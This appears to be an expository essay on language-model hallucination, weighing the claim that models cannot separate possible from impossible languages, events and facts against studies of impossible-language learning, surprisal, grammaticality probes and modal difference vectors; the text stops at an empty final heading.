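# Why large language models hallucinate, and whether they can tell the possible from the impossible

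## What a hallucination is and what the claim says

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that such a model states as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. They told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

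The group also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each invented a different title and named a different university. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that in November 2025 three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model, each gave a different wrong expansion of the obscure abbreviation "PGGB".

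One explanation for why a program would produce a date it had no basis for is that language models cannot tell the possible from the impossible. This explanation draws on *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), an essay by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI director Jeffrey Watumull. Judging the explanation requires some knowledge of how a model produces a date.

### From the next word to a whole answer

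A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities. Once "all" has been added, "the" might get 0.77. The units are actually tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. For instance, the name DEEPSEEK can be split into the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K.

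Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a longer text. In the example, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general

$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = p(w_1) \times p(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \cdots \times p(w_n \mid w_1 \ldots w_{n-1}),$$

where the upright bar means "given". So a model that only ever predicts the next token also fixes a probability for every sentence and every document. The conversion works in the other direction too, since any set of probabilities over whole texts implies probabilities for each next word. For this reason Kalai and colleagues put little weight on the popular complaint that hallucination comes from writing one word at a time. People also speak one word at a time.

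A language model also answers questions by sampling one token at a time. Given "Who wrote the book *The Origin of Species*?" and a cue to answer, a decent model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". After a question about an obscure person's birthday, the candidates are the days of the year and phrases such as "I don't know". If no day is much more probable than the others, sampling can still return one, and a second run may well return a different one. The model draws tokens the same way whether or not the training text contained the date.

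The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. If that probability was one half, the penalty is about 0.7. If it was one in a thousand, the penalty is about 6.9, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A later paper from the company, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), specifies that the text consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books.

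Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on this kind of prediction can learn that peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2 and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. It can also learn to expect "he" after "the professor said that". The penalty does not distinguish between lessons in grammar, arithmetic and prejudice.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. DeepSeek first trained its base model further on 1.5 million examples of requests with good responses. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the kind that score well. DeepSeek used fixed rules to score mathematics problems that had a definite result, test cases to score programs, and a separately trained model to score answers that no rule could check.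 Post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million hours of processor time used for the whole training, so nearly all the computing went into predicting text. The finished assistant correctly answered 24.9 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, many of them obscure. That figure does not separate wrong answers from refusals.

### Hallucination, confabulation and calibration

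Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for many faults, from garbling a document the user supplied to making false claims about the world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the 2025 paper, defines hallucinations more narrowly as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The model must also present the falsehood as fact, so an assistant that invents a birthday for a character in a story the user requested is not hallucinating.

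Kalai and colleagues count any response without an error as valid, including "I don't know." DeepSeek-V3 could therefore have given a valid response to the birthday question by saying it didn't know, whatever its training text contained, and the user had more or less asked it to do so.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the same model with the same instructions sometimes names the right variant of a protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from cases where a model consistently repeats a popular misconception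 from its training data, misleads in pursuit of a reward, or makes systematic reasoning errors. They think that grouping such different mechanisms together is unhelpful, and the birthday example supports this view. Confabulations arise where the model lacks the knowledge, and a typical symptom is giving three different dates in three attempts, which someone who asked only once would have missed because they would have seen a single confident date.

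Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often it is right. A weather forecaster, the standard comparison, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 days a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but a date sampled from them will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues use this difference between calibration and accuracy in a theorem about base models. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

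### What Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull argue

The essay appeared in *The New York Times* on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after the release of ChatGPT. It is mainly about explanation. Suppose someone holds an apple and lets it go. "The apple falls" describes what happened, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" predicts it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall because of gravity, and that without gravity the apple would not have fallen. Explaining therefore involves a view of what could and could not happen. Chomsky and colleagues argue that machine learning can only describe and predict, and they call the lack of this further capacity the "deepest flaw" of programs like ChatGPT.

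They make the same point about language. On Chomsky's account, children are born with a universal grammar, an inherited set of constraints on what a human language can be like, which lets them build a grammar from very little evidence. A language model, they argue, has no such constraints and will learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". The same applies to facts, since a machine learning system can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. A system that can learn anything has no grounds for ruling anything out, so it has only probabilities that change with the data.

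They argue that probability is a poor substitute because good theories are often improbable. They offer Einstein's account of the falling apple, in which mass bends space-time, as an unlikely idea that explains why apples fall. Improbable things are rare but still allowed, unlike impossible things, which a rule excludes.

The essay also makes a testable prediction. Chomsky and colleagues suggest that a model may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anybody, when it means that there is no point in talking to John. The misreading would come from an analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other. They close by charging that such programs cannot balance creativity with constraint. In their view, the programs either "overgenerate", producing both truths and falsehoods and endorsing both ethical and unethical decisions, or "undergenerate",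 committing to nothing. As evidence of undergeneration, they print a conversation in which Watumull asks ChatGPT whether making Mars habitable would be moral and gets a survey of opinions.

Chomsky and colleagues do not discuss hallucination or offer a theory of why a model gives a particular wrong answer. The causal claim is a reading of their essay that rests mostly on the word "overgenerate". The argument is roughly that a speaker who can rule out what could not be the case has a filter on what to assert, while a language model lacks this filter and so produces falsehoods along with truths. The reading is natural, but it goes beyond what the essay says. Chomsky and colleagues grant that human explanations can be false, and they treat the risk of being wrong as part of thinking. In their view, the machine lacks the criticism that afterwards narrows down the possibilities.

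Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, replied within days in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, disclosing that he was on leave to work at OpenAI. He had tried the "stubborn" sentence on ChatGPT that morning, and it seemed to interpret the sentence correctly from context. He wrote that ChatGPT refused to take sides on Mars because OpenAI had chosen to train it that way, through reinforcement learning, for the sake of a consumer product. He also thought that a model trained on false data would inevitably learn false facts or false grammars.

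This retort seems right about the flat earth. A child with nothing but flat-earth books would also grow up misinformed, and anyone who learns facts from other people runs that risk. The retort is weaker against the argument about grammar, because Chomsky and colleagues hold that no child could pick up certain grammars in the normal way, whatever the data. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models learn those grammars just as easily as others, and one sentence tried on one morning is little evidence.

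### Four distinctions in one claim

The word "possible" has several meanings in the essay. The universal grammar example is about possible languages, the apple example is about possible events, and the flat earth example is about whether a claim is true. The birthday example is about whether the model has the information at all. So a critic who says that language models "cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible" might mean any of four failures.

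- **Possible and impossible languages.** The rules in question are those of human grammar. A stock example of an impossible language is one that forms questions by reversing the whole sentence, word by word.
- **Possible and impossible events.** Here the laws of nature do the excluding. A released apple that hangs in the air near the ground, with nothing holding it up, is impossible; one that lands balanced on its stem is only improbable.
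- **True and false statements.** A false statement may describe something that could easily have been so.
- **What the model knows and does not know.** "Knows" means no more than that training has left the model able to give the right answer reliably, as models generally can for Einstein's birthday.

A model could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might write flawless English about floating apples, or give a correct date by a lucky guess.

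The statement that Kalai's birthday is 3 July is grammatical but false, though no law of nature or logic prevented it from being true. Even someone who understood completely what can and cannot happen would have no reason to reject it without a record of the birth or some other information about Kalai. DeepSeek-V3 gave three real dates in the requested format, and never an impossible one such as 31 June. Three answers are a tiny sample, but the error in them was that the model gave a date without the information to support it.

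Kalai and colleagues give "There are 3 L's in SPELL" as an example of an error. The sentence is logically impossible as long as English spells the word with two Ls, and a reader can confirm this by counting, without looking anything up. Models do make mistakes of this sort. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other assistants gave answers as high as 7.

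Miscounted letters fit the claim much better than birthdays do, because here the model asserted something that could not be true. But DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained from the same base model as V3, got the correct count of 1. It writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it spelled the word letter by letter. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's miscount largely to a model poorly suited to the task, since its tokens hide the individual letters. R1 got around this without any new fact about the world. This approach can't fix a wrong birthday, because no amount of reasoning can derive a particular person's date of birth.

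## Whether models separate possible languages from impossible ones

Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks a constraint that all human grammars are supposed to share. The usual example is a language with a rule that counts words, such as "put the negative word third after the verb". No known language has such a rule. Human grammars work with phrases nested inside phrases, so an English verb agrees with its subject however many words come between them. To test the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones, researchers can invent an impossible language and train a model on it.

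In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) built a counting language out of English. They took sentences like "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" and replaced the verb's ending with a separate marker, S. Putting the marker right after the verb gives "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", which is still close to English. The impossible version puts it four words after the verb, giving "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", so a speaker would have to count words to know where it goes.

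Linguists have no agreed list of what is impossible, and the evidence about people is thin. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that one of the main studies examined only one person. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2003 experiment in which volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language. But the same experiment also supports the opposite view, because according to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025), it showed that the brain's language networks become progressively inhibited while people process such rules. Perhaps people can solve a counting rule as a puzzle without acquiring it as a child acquires speech.

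Researchers can test whether a model separates possible languages from impossible ones in two ways, which can give different results. They can train one copy of an untrained model on English and another on altered English, and see which learns faster. Or they can check whether a trained model gives ungrammatical sentences a lower probability than grammatical ones. Chomsky and his co-authors made a claim about ease of learning, which the first test measures. A model with no initial preference for possible languages could still do very well on the second test because it had trained on so much English.

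Both tests rely on surprisal, which measures how improbable a word was for the model given the words before it:

$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}).$$

Surprisal is the pretraining penalty calculated with base-2 logarithms, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit. Studies of learning usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity on text it was not trained on means that the model has learned the language better.

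### Ease of learning

To support its claim, the 2023 essay linked to one experiment, a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers. Mitchell and Bowers trained recurrent networks, an older design, on reversed sentences and other unnatural material, and the networks still learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. Kallini and colleagues wanted a broader test on the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with a little over 100 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. They trained it from scratch on BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child might encounter, and on altered copies of the same text. They repeated the training five times for each language.

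Random shuffling of every sentence gave the highest perplexity. Next came languages that reorder all sentences of the same length in the same arbitrary way, and then languages that shuffle words only within small windows. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity of this group throughout training. Perplexity on reversed sentences was much closer to that of their control, and the counting languages were closer still.

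Because the counting languages differed so little in overall perplexity, Kallini and colleagues measured the surprisal of the marker. It was lowest when the marker directly followed the verb. The models also learned, though less well, to expect the marker four words after the verb, and they tracked the subject's number through much the same internal steps in both cases. The researchers suspect that GPT-2's preference comes from information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close together.

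Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that a randomly shuffled language has no word order to learn, so any learner would do badly on it. They also argue that the fixed shuffles amount to a different arbitrary language for each sentence length, and that several languages are harder to learn than one. On the remaining alterations, they argue, GPT-2 did almost as well as on English. Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 study, answer that every altered language was harder than its control. They add that a model can be informative about human languages even if it can also learn others.

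Both descriptions fit the results, since the differences all point the same way and many of them are small. But a small, consistent difference is enough to refute the essay's claim of "equal facility", though it would not show that the model has anything like a universal grammar. Tim Hunter, as summarized by Leivada and colleagues, also pointed out that the comparison mixes up counting with distance, because the control marker sits next to its verb while the counted marker sits far away. A fair control would be a natural rule that links distant words through phrase structure.

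*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the small differences hold up in other languages by training GPT-2 on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that the content matched. In 11 of them, the natural language had lower perplexity than all its altered versions at every checkpoint. The exception was Italian, where the version with neighbouring words swapped had slightly lower perplexity, though the difference was not statistically significant. The separation broke down when the study pooled the languages. Natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three.

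Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, came to a more negative conclusion with the same model. They took 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of nine languages, from Danish to Hebrew, and altered each language in six ways:

- shuffling the whole sentence in a fixed order that depends on its length;
- swapping neighbouring words;
- reversing the whole sentence;
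- reversing the sentence from a randomly placed marker onwards;
- swapping the first and third words;
- placing a marker three tokens after each verb.

That made 54 comparisons between a natural language and an altered one. When an alteration needed an extra marker, the group added one to the natural text too, so that the marker could not explain a difference. They recorded perplexity every 100 training batches and counted a comparison as going the expected way if the natural language's average perplexity was lower.

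It did so in 28 of the 54 comparisons. The p-value is 0.892, meaning that a fair coin tossed 54 times would land at least that far from an even split about 89 percent of the time. In most pairs the two learning curves almost coincided. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages. Reversing the whole sentence made it harder in only two, and so did swapping the first and third words. The result for full reversal fits the idea of information locality, because reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words next to each other. Languages differed from one another far more than from their own altered versions.

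The same model may have given such different results because Ziv and colleagues used a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a different amount of text and different training settings. The tokenizer may matter a good deal. GPT-2's usual one cuts "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so the shuffles in the 2024 study scattered pieces of words, whereas Ziv and colleagues moved whole words. Neither study isolates the tokenizer's effect. Ziv and colleagues concede that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a real link between ease of learning and human language should survive such changes. That seems fair, because if changes in training settings can erase the preference, it is much weaker than the constraint that Chomsky ascribes to children.

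Current models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2 small, and the preference might grow or shrink with size. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity was higher on each altered language than on its natural control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
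|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Reversal from a marker onwards | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

The gap shrank wherever the alteration followed a rule, but for the random shuffle it grew within the Qwen family, from 33.6 percent in the smallest model to 39.3 percent in the largest. Jia and colleagues take this as support for Chomsky's side, since large models nearly master the counting language.

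Unlike the GPT-2 experiment, this one started with large models already trained on trillions of tokens, which Jia and colleagues then trained further on altered English. The results show that a model already trained on English can adapt to a systematic distortion of it, much as the volunteers adapted to false Italian. The experiment did not test whether an untrained model of that size would learn English more easily than the altered versions. Smaller experiments still find a difference, including one in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which used alterations chosen to bear more closely on sentence structure than random shuffling does.

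### Judgement after learning

Leivada and colleagues tested models that had already been trained. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the end of each in four ways. "Cold beer" is grammatical but less frequent, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is odd given what people normally drink, and "cold laptops" makes no sense as a drink. They then measured how much each change raised the surprisal of the sentence in eight models with about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. If surprisal tracked grammar, "water cold" should have raised it most.

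It did not do so in any of the eight models. The nonsensical endings raised surprisal significantly more than the ungrammatical ones in every model, by 2.3 to 4.7 on average. The merely odd endings did not differ significantly from the ungrammatical ones in seven models and raised surprisal more in the eighth, a DeepSeek model. All three kinds of violation raised surprisal well above the level for "cold beer", so the models were sensitive to bad grammar. But no one could have told from a high surprisal alone whether the cause was grammar or meaning.

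The test covers only one kind of grammatical error, and a mild one. "A glass of water" is a very common phrase, which makes much of the ungrammatical sentence highly predictable. Spanish regularly puts adjectives after nouns, and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on several languages may have learned the pattern from Spanish.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect their result. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence as the product of a message *m* that someone wants to convey and a variable *g* that records whether the wording follows the grammar. The probability of a sentence *s* is then

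$$P(s) = \sum_{m,g} P(s \mid m,g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m).$$

A grammatical sentence with a very unlikely message can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical sentence with a likely one. For example, "cold laptops" may be less probable than "water cold" because its message is stranger, even though "water cold" is ungrammatical. To isolate grammar, a researcher has to hold the message fixed, for instance by comparing "The moons emerge" with "The moons emerges".

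Hu and colleagues checked this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. In about 80 percent of the English pairs, models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences, the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical ones overlapped heavily, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. Chomsky had predicted such an overlap in 1957, using "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a grammatical sentence that nobody would expect to encounter. So the findings of Leivada and colleagues are much stronger evidence against using surprisal as a grammar test than against the idea that models have learned grammar.

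One way around the problem is to look inside the model. While processing a sentence, a model represents it as a long list of numbers. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, averaged these lists over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, and used the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences. They tested this classifier, called a probe, on 25 models using 67 sets of English sentences. It beat chance on 94 percent of the sets in the best model and on 13 percent in the smallest.

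Li and Kim then built probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that relying on probability would give the wrong answer. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Larger models therefore seem to register grammaticality separately from probability, although Li and Kim have not established how a model makes the distinction, and even their successful probes made many errors.

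### False answers in good grammar

This evidence weakens the essay's claim about grammar, but it doesn't show that models have a human-like universal grammar. It has little bearing on hallucination, because language models hardly ever produce ungrammatical sentences in ordinary use, whatever preference they started with for possible languages over impossible ones. For example, DeepSeek-V3's answers were grammatical when it gave wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai.

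The formula from Hu and colleagues shows why even a strict bias towards human grammar would not have prevented such answers. For a grammatical sentence, the sum is roughly (1 − ε)*P*(*m*), where ε is the small chance of a slip in wording. If one sentence gives Kalai's birthday as 3 July and another gives the true date, the factor for grammar is the same in both and cancels when they are compared. That leaves only the probability of each message, which depends on what the model has learned about birthdays and about Kalai, so a filter against false answers would have to work on the message. Consistent with this, the probes that Li and Kim built to detect grammaticality seldom worked on sentences that differed in truth, plausibility or similar properties.

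## Whether models separate possible events from impossible ones

Knowledge of what can happen could serve as a filter on the message. It wouldn't help a model choose between two birthdays, but it should stop the model from recommending fire as a way to chill a drink. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses this example to distinguish four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable. Chilling it with snow is improbable, since it works but few people do it. Chilling it with fire is impossible because the laws of nature exclude it, although a fairy tale could include a fire that cools. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because chilling takes some physical thing, and no change in the laws of nature would turn yesterday into one. Snow and fire illustrate the contrast that Chomsky and his co-authors draw between the improbable and the impossible.

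People draw these boundaries fairly well. Hu, Sosa and Ullman wrote 70 phrases with an ending of each kind and asked 149 people to sort them. The participants agreed with the researchers on 96 percent of the probable events, 55 percent of the improbable ones, 63 percent of the impossible ones and 83 percent of the inconceivable ones. When they disagreed about an improbable event, they usually called it probable. They called improbable events impossible only 7 percent of the time, and impossible events improbable 12 percent of the time.

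A second group of 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. The average ratings were 92 for probable events, 46 for improbable, 5 for impossible and 4 for inconceivable. People therefore distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones while rating both as about equally unlikely, so they must be using something besides likelihood. This is a reason to be careful with tests that use only the probabilities a language model gives.

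### Evidence from sentence probabilities

An early study, *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022), tested five base models on pairs of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so word frequency alone can't explain why a model gives one a higher probability. The models, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters, gave the possible version the higher probability in 93 to 98 percent of 128 pairs. In another 129 pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", both events can happen but one is less likely. The models gave the more likely version the higher probability in 74 to 84 percent of these.

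On average, people rated the more plausible sentence higher in all of the laptop pairs and 95 percent of the nanny pairs. The perfect score is partly due to Kauf and colleagues dropping participants who did not rate sentences like the laptop one as clearly less plausible. A bigger problem is that the possible events in the laptop pairs were also ordinary, so a model that tracked only how familiar events are could have produced the same pattern. A test has to compare unusual but possible events with impossible ones to separate the effect of possibility from that of familiarity.

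Hu, Sosa and Ullman measured the surprisal of each ending given the beginning of the phrase, using five models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. In every model, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. The differences remained after they controlled for how often each ending occurs in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. Words like "yesterday" are more common there than the other endings, which should have made them less surprising. A program that predicted words only from counts of word sequences in the same collection could not separate the four kinds of event, so the models had learned something more general than which phrases people have written.

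These results are averages, though, and the endings were not chosen to mislead. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still favour the possible ending when an impossible one is more closely related to the topic of the sentence. For example, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" has the possible endings "doctor", "patient" and "guest", and the impossible endings "medication" and "stamp". "Medication" is much more closely related to cures than "guest" is. The researchers gave dozens of base models 154 English sentence pairs for each comparison and counted how often the possible sentence got the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent.

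| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Correct, from worst model to best |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95–100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 86–98% |
| patient (unusual, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99% |
| patient (unusual, related) | medication (related) | 69–79% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43% |

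In the last comparison, every model did worse than guessing. The same comparison in Mandarin, with 57 pairs, gave scores between 22 and 50 percent. Larger models did not do better. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, had the lowest English score, while an older Gemma with 7 billion scored 41 percent. Michaelov and colleagues also tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at many points in training. Their scores on the other comparisons generally improved during training, but on this one they never rose above chance.

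Models seem to favor related words because such words often do appear in a passage, and expecting them usually improves next-word prediction. Some of the preference for "medication" might also come from sentences that continue after that word, such as one in which a medication company makes the discovery. Michaelov and colleagues put a full stop after the last word to reduce this problem.

The studies also differ in what they call impossible. A verb like "discover" requires a living subject, which "medication" is not. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes such sentences as inconceivable, along with the laptop that bought a teacher. By that classification, only *Shades of Zero* tested the boundary between snow and fire, and the laptop and medication tests did not. Sentence probability still fails as a test under this classification. Inconceivable events should be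 the easiest to tell from possible ones, but a related word was enough to give them the higher probability. Probability depends on what the passage is about as well as on what can happen, much as it depends on both grammar and meaning.

### Difference vectors

Lepori and colleagues therefore looked inside the models, with a method close to the one Li and Kim used for grammar. They started from the *Shades of Zero* phrases, turned into pairs of sentences such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone chilled a drink using fire." They ran the model on each sentence separately. A model processes text in successive stages called layers, each with its own list of numbers for every token. The researchers recorded the list at the final full stop, where the model has taken in the whole sentence, and subtracted the list for the impossible sentence from the list for the probable one. Averaging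 these differences over all *n* pairs gives what they call a modal difference vector:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{\text{probable}} - r_i^{\text{impossible}}\right).$$

The averaging cancels much of what is specific to drinks or cakes and keeps what the pairs have in common. To classify a new pair, the researchers multiply each sentence's list by the vector, number by number, and add up the products. The sentence with the higher total counts as the probable one. Suppose the lists had two numbers, the vector was (2, −1), and two new sentences gave (3, 1) and (1, 2). Their totals would be 5 and 0, so the first sentence would count as the probable one.

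Lepori and colleagues made a separate vector for each of the six pairings of the four categories. They chose the layer by building the vector from four fifths of the phrases and testing it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been tested. They then tested the vectors on sentences from three other studies, including the laptop pairs and sentences of the medication type. The eleven models were four sizes of GPT-2 and seven newer models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with up to 13 billion parameters.

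In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probabilities on every pairing available from the other studies' sentences. They reliably sorted pairs such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence ending in "microscope", on which probabilities were systematically misleading. One control method also did well on those pairs. It took the directions along which the model's internal numbers vary most on ordinary Wikipedia text and picked the one that sorted the categories best. But it did poorly on the laptop pairs, and only the difference vectors did well on both kinds of pair.

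There is less evidence about events that break a law of nature. Only one of the three outside datasets contained any, such as "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings." The vectors' success on "microscope" and "laptop" is evidence about inconceivable events, not about events that break a law of nature, such as the fire example.

Below 2 billion parameters the results were mixed, and probabilities separated probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did. The *Shades of Zero* phrases are inconceivable because they put something abstract, such as a sigh, where a physical thing belongs, while the laptop sentences put an object where a living thing belongs. The smaller models apparently had no single direction that covered both. So a vector built from one kind of violation began to work on another at roughly 2 billion parameters, and a negative result from GPT-2 is weak evidence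 about current models, which are far larger. But size was not the only difference, because four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2, which trained on much less text than the newer models.

This also explains how a larger model can separate possible events from impossible ones better internally without doing so in its output. The Pythia models never learned to prefer "guest" to "medication", but a preference between two words reflects everything that makes a word likely, while a difference vector can isolate one of those factors.

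Lepori and colleagues also used a sentence's scores on three of the vectors to predict what share of people would call the event possible. Five percent of people thought someone could clean a cloud. The vectors in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters predicted 9 percent, while sentence probability predicted 57 percent. For staying awake for five days, 53 percent of people said it was possible, and the vectors predicted 67 percent. For five years, 5 percent said it was possible, the vectors predicted 25 percent, and sentence probability predicted 60 percent. These are selected examples, but the vectors also fitted people's answers better than sentence probability did across three sets of judgements.

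### The order of learning

Lepori and colleagues found that models separated the inconceivable from the other three categories first, then the probable from the impossible, then the probable from the improbable, and finally the improbable from the impossible. The order was the same whether they compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, or early and late stages in the training of a single OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. *Shades of Zero* found much the same with surprisal, using ten saved copies of an earlier OLMo model that had seen from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The improbable and the impossible (snow and fire) separated later than the other neighbouring pairs.

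The distinction in the essay's argument, between improbable and impossible events, is the hardest for a model to learn, though larger models do learn it to some degree. Vague labels probably don't explain the difficulty. People disagreed far more about whether an event was probable or improbable than about whether it was improbable or impossible, yet the models separated the first pair earlier. More likely, text gives more help with the other distinctions. People write most about probable events, and descriptions of inconceivable ones break patterns in how verbs combine with nouns. But snow and fire are both rare in text as ways to chill a drink, so a model needs some grasp of heat to tell that only snow would work.

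Young children have the same difficulty. They can tell ordinary events from impossible ones, but often say that improbable events could not happen. The similarity is suggestive, but it does not show that children and models make this mistake in the same way.

It is also unclear what the last vector to appear captures. Lepori and colleagues compared sentences' positions along each vector with human ratings of the same sentences. The vector separating probable from improbable events correlated closely with how likely people thought an event was. The vector separating improbable from impossible events correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, how easy the scene is to picture, whether the sentence makes sense and whether it is grammatical. A vector that sorts events correctly may therefore reflect a mix of cues that usually accompany impossibility, without representing any law of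 nature.

### From a signal to an effect

Researchers can sometimes read a distinction out of a model even though it doesn't affect what the model writes. To check whether this one does, Lepori and colleagues added the vectors to a model's internal numbers while it completed sentences, a technique called steering. They tested two small models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, on 30 sentence openings.

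One opening was "Someone fixed the car with a". Without steering, Gemma continued with "hammer and a screwdriver" or "new engine". Steering it towards improbable endings produced "piece of wood" and "rubber band", steering it towards impossible ones produced "broken mirror", and steering it towards inconceivable ones produced "smile". The unsteered models also assigned lower probabilities to the steered endings, and these probabilities fell in the expected order from improbable to impossible to inconceivable.

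Many outputs did not fit the category they were steered towards. Steering towards the impossible produced "laser" as a way to measure furniture, which is possible, and steering Llama towards the inconceivable produced someone hitting a ball with a bat. Some completions contained scraps of web-page code. The researchers chose the steering strength by looking at which outputs seemed better. Steering would also be expected to raise surprisal if it merely damaged the text. The experiment makes it likely that the vectors somewhat influence what a model writes, but it does not establish that a model relies on them in selecting what to assert. A more direct test would be to remove the vectors and see whether the model then recommends impossible things.

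### When an association competes with a constraint

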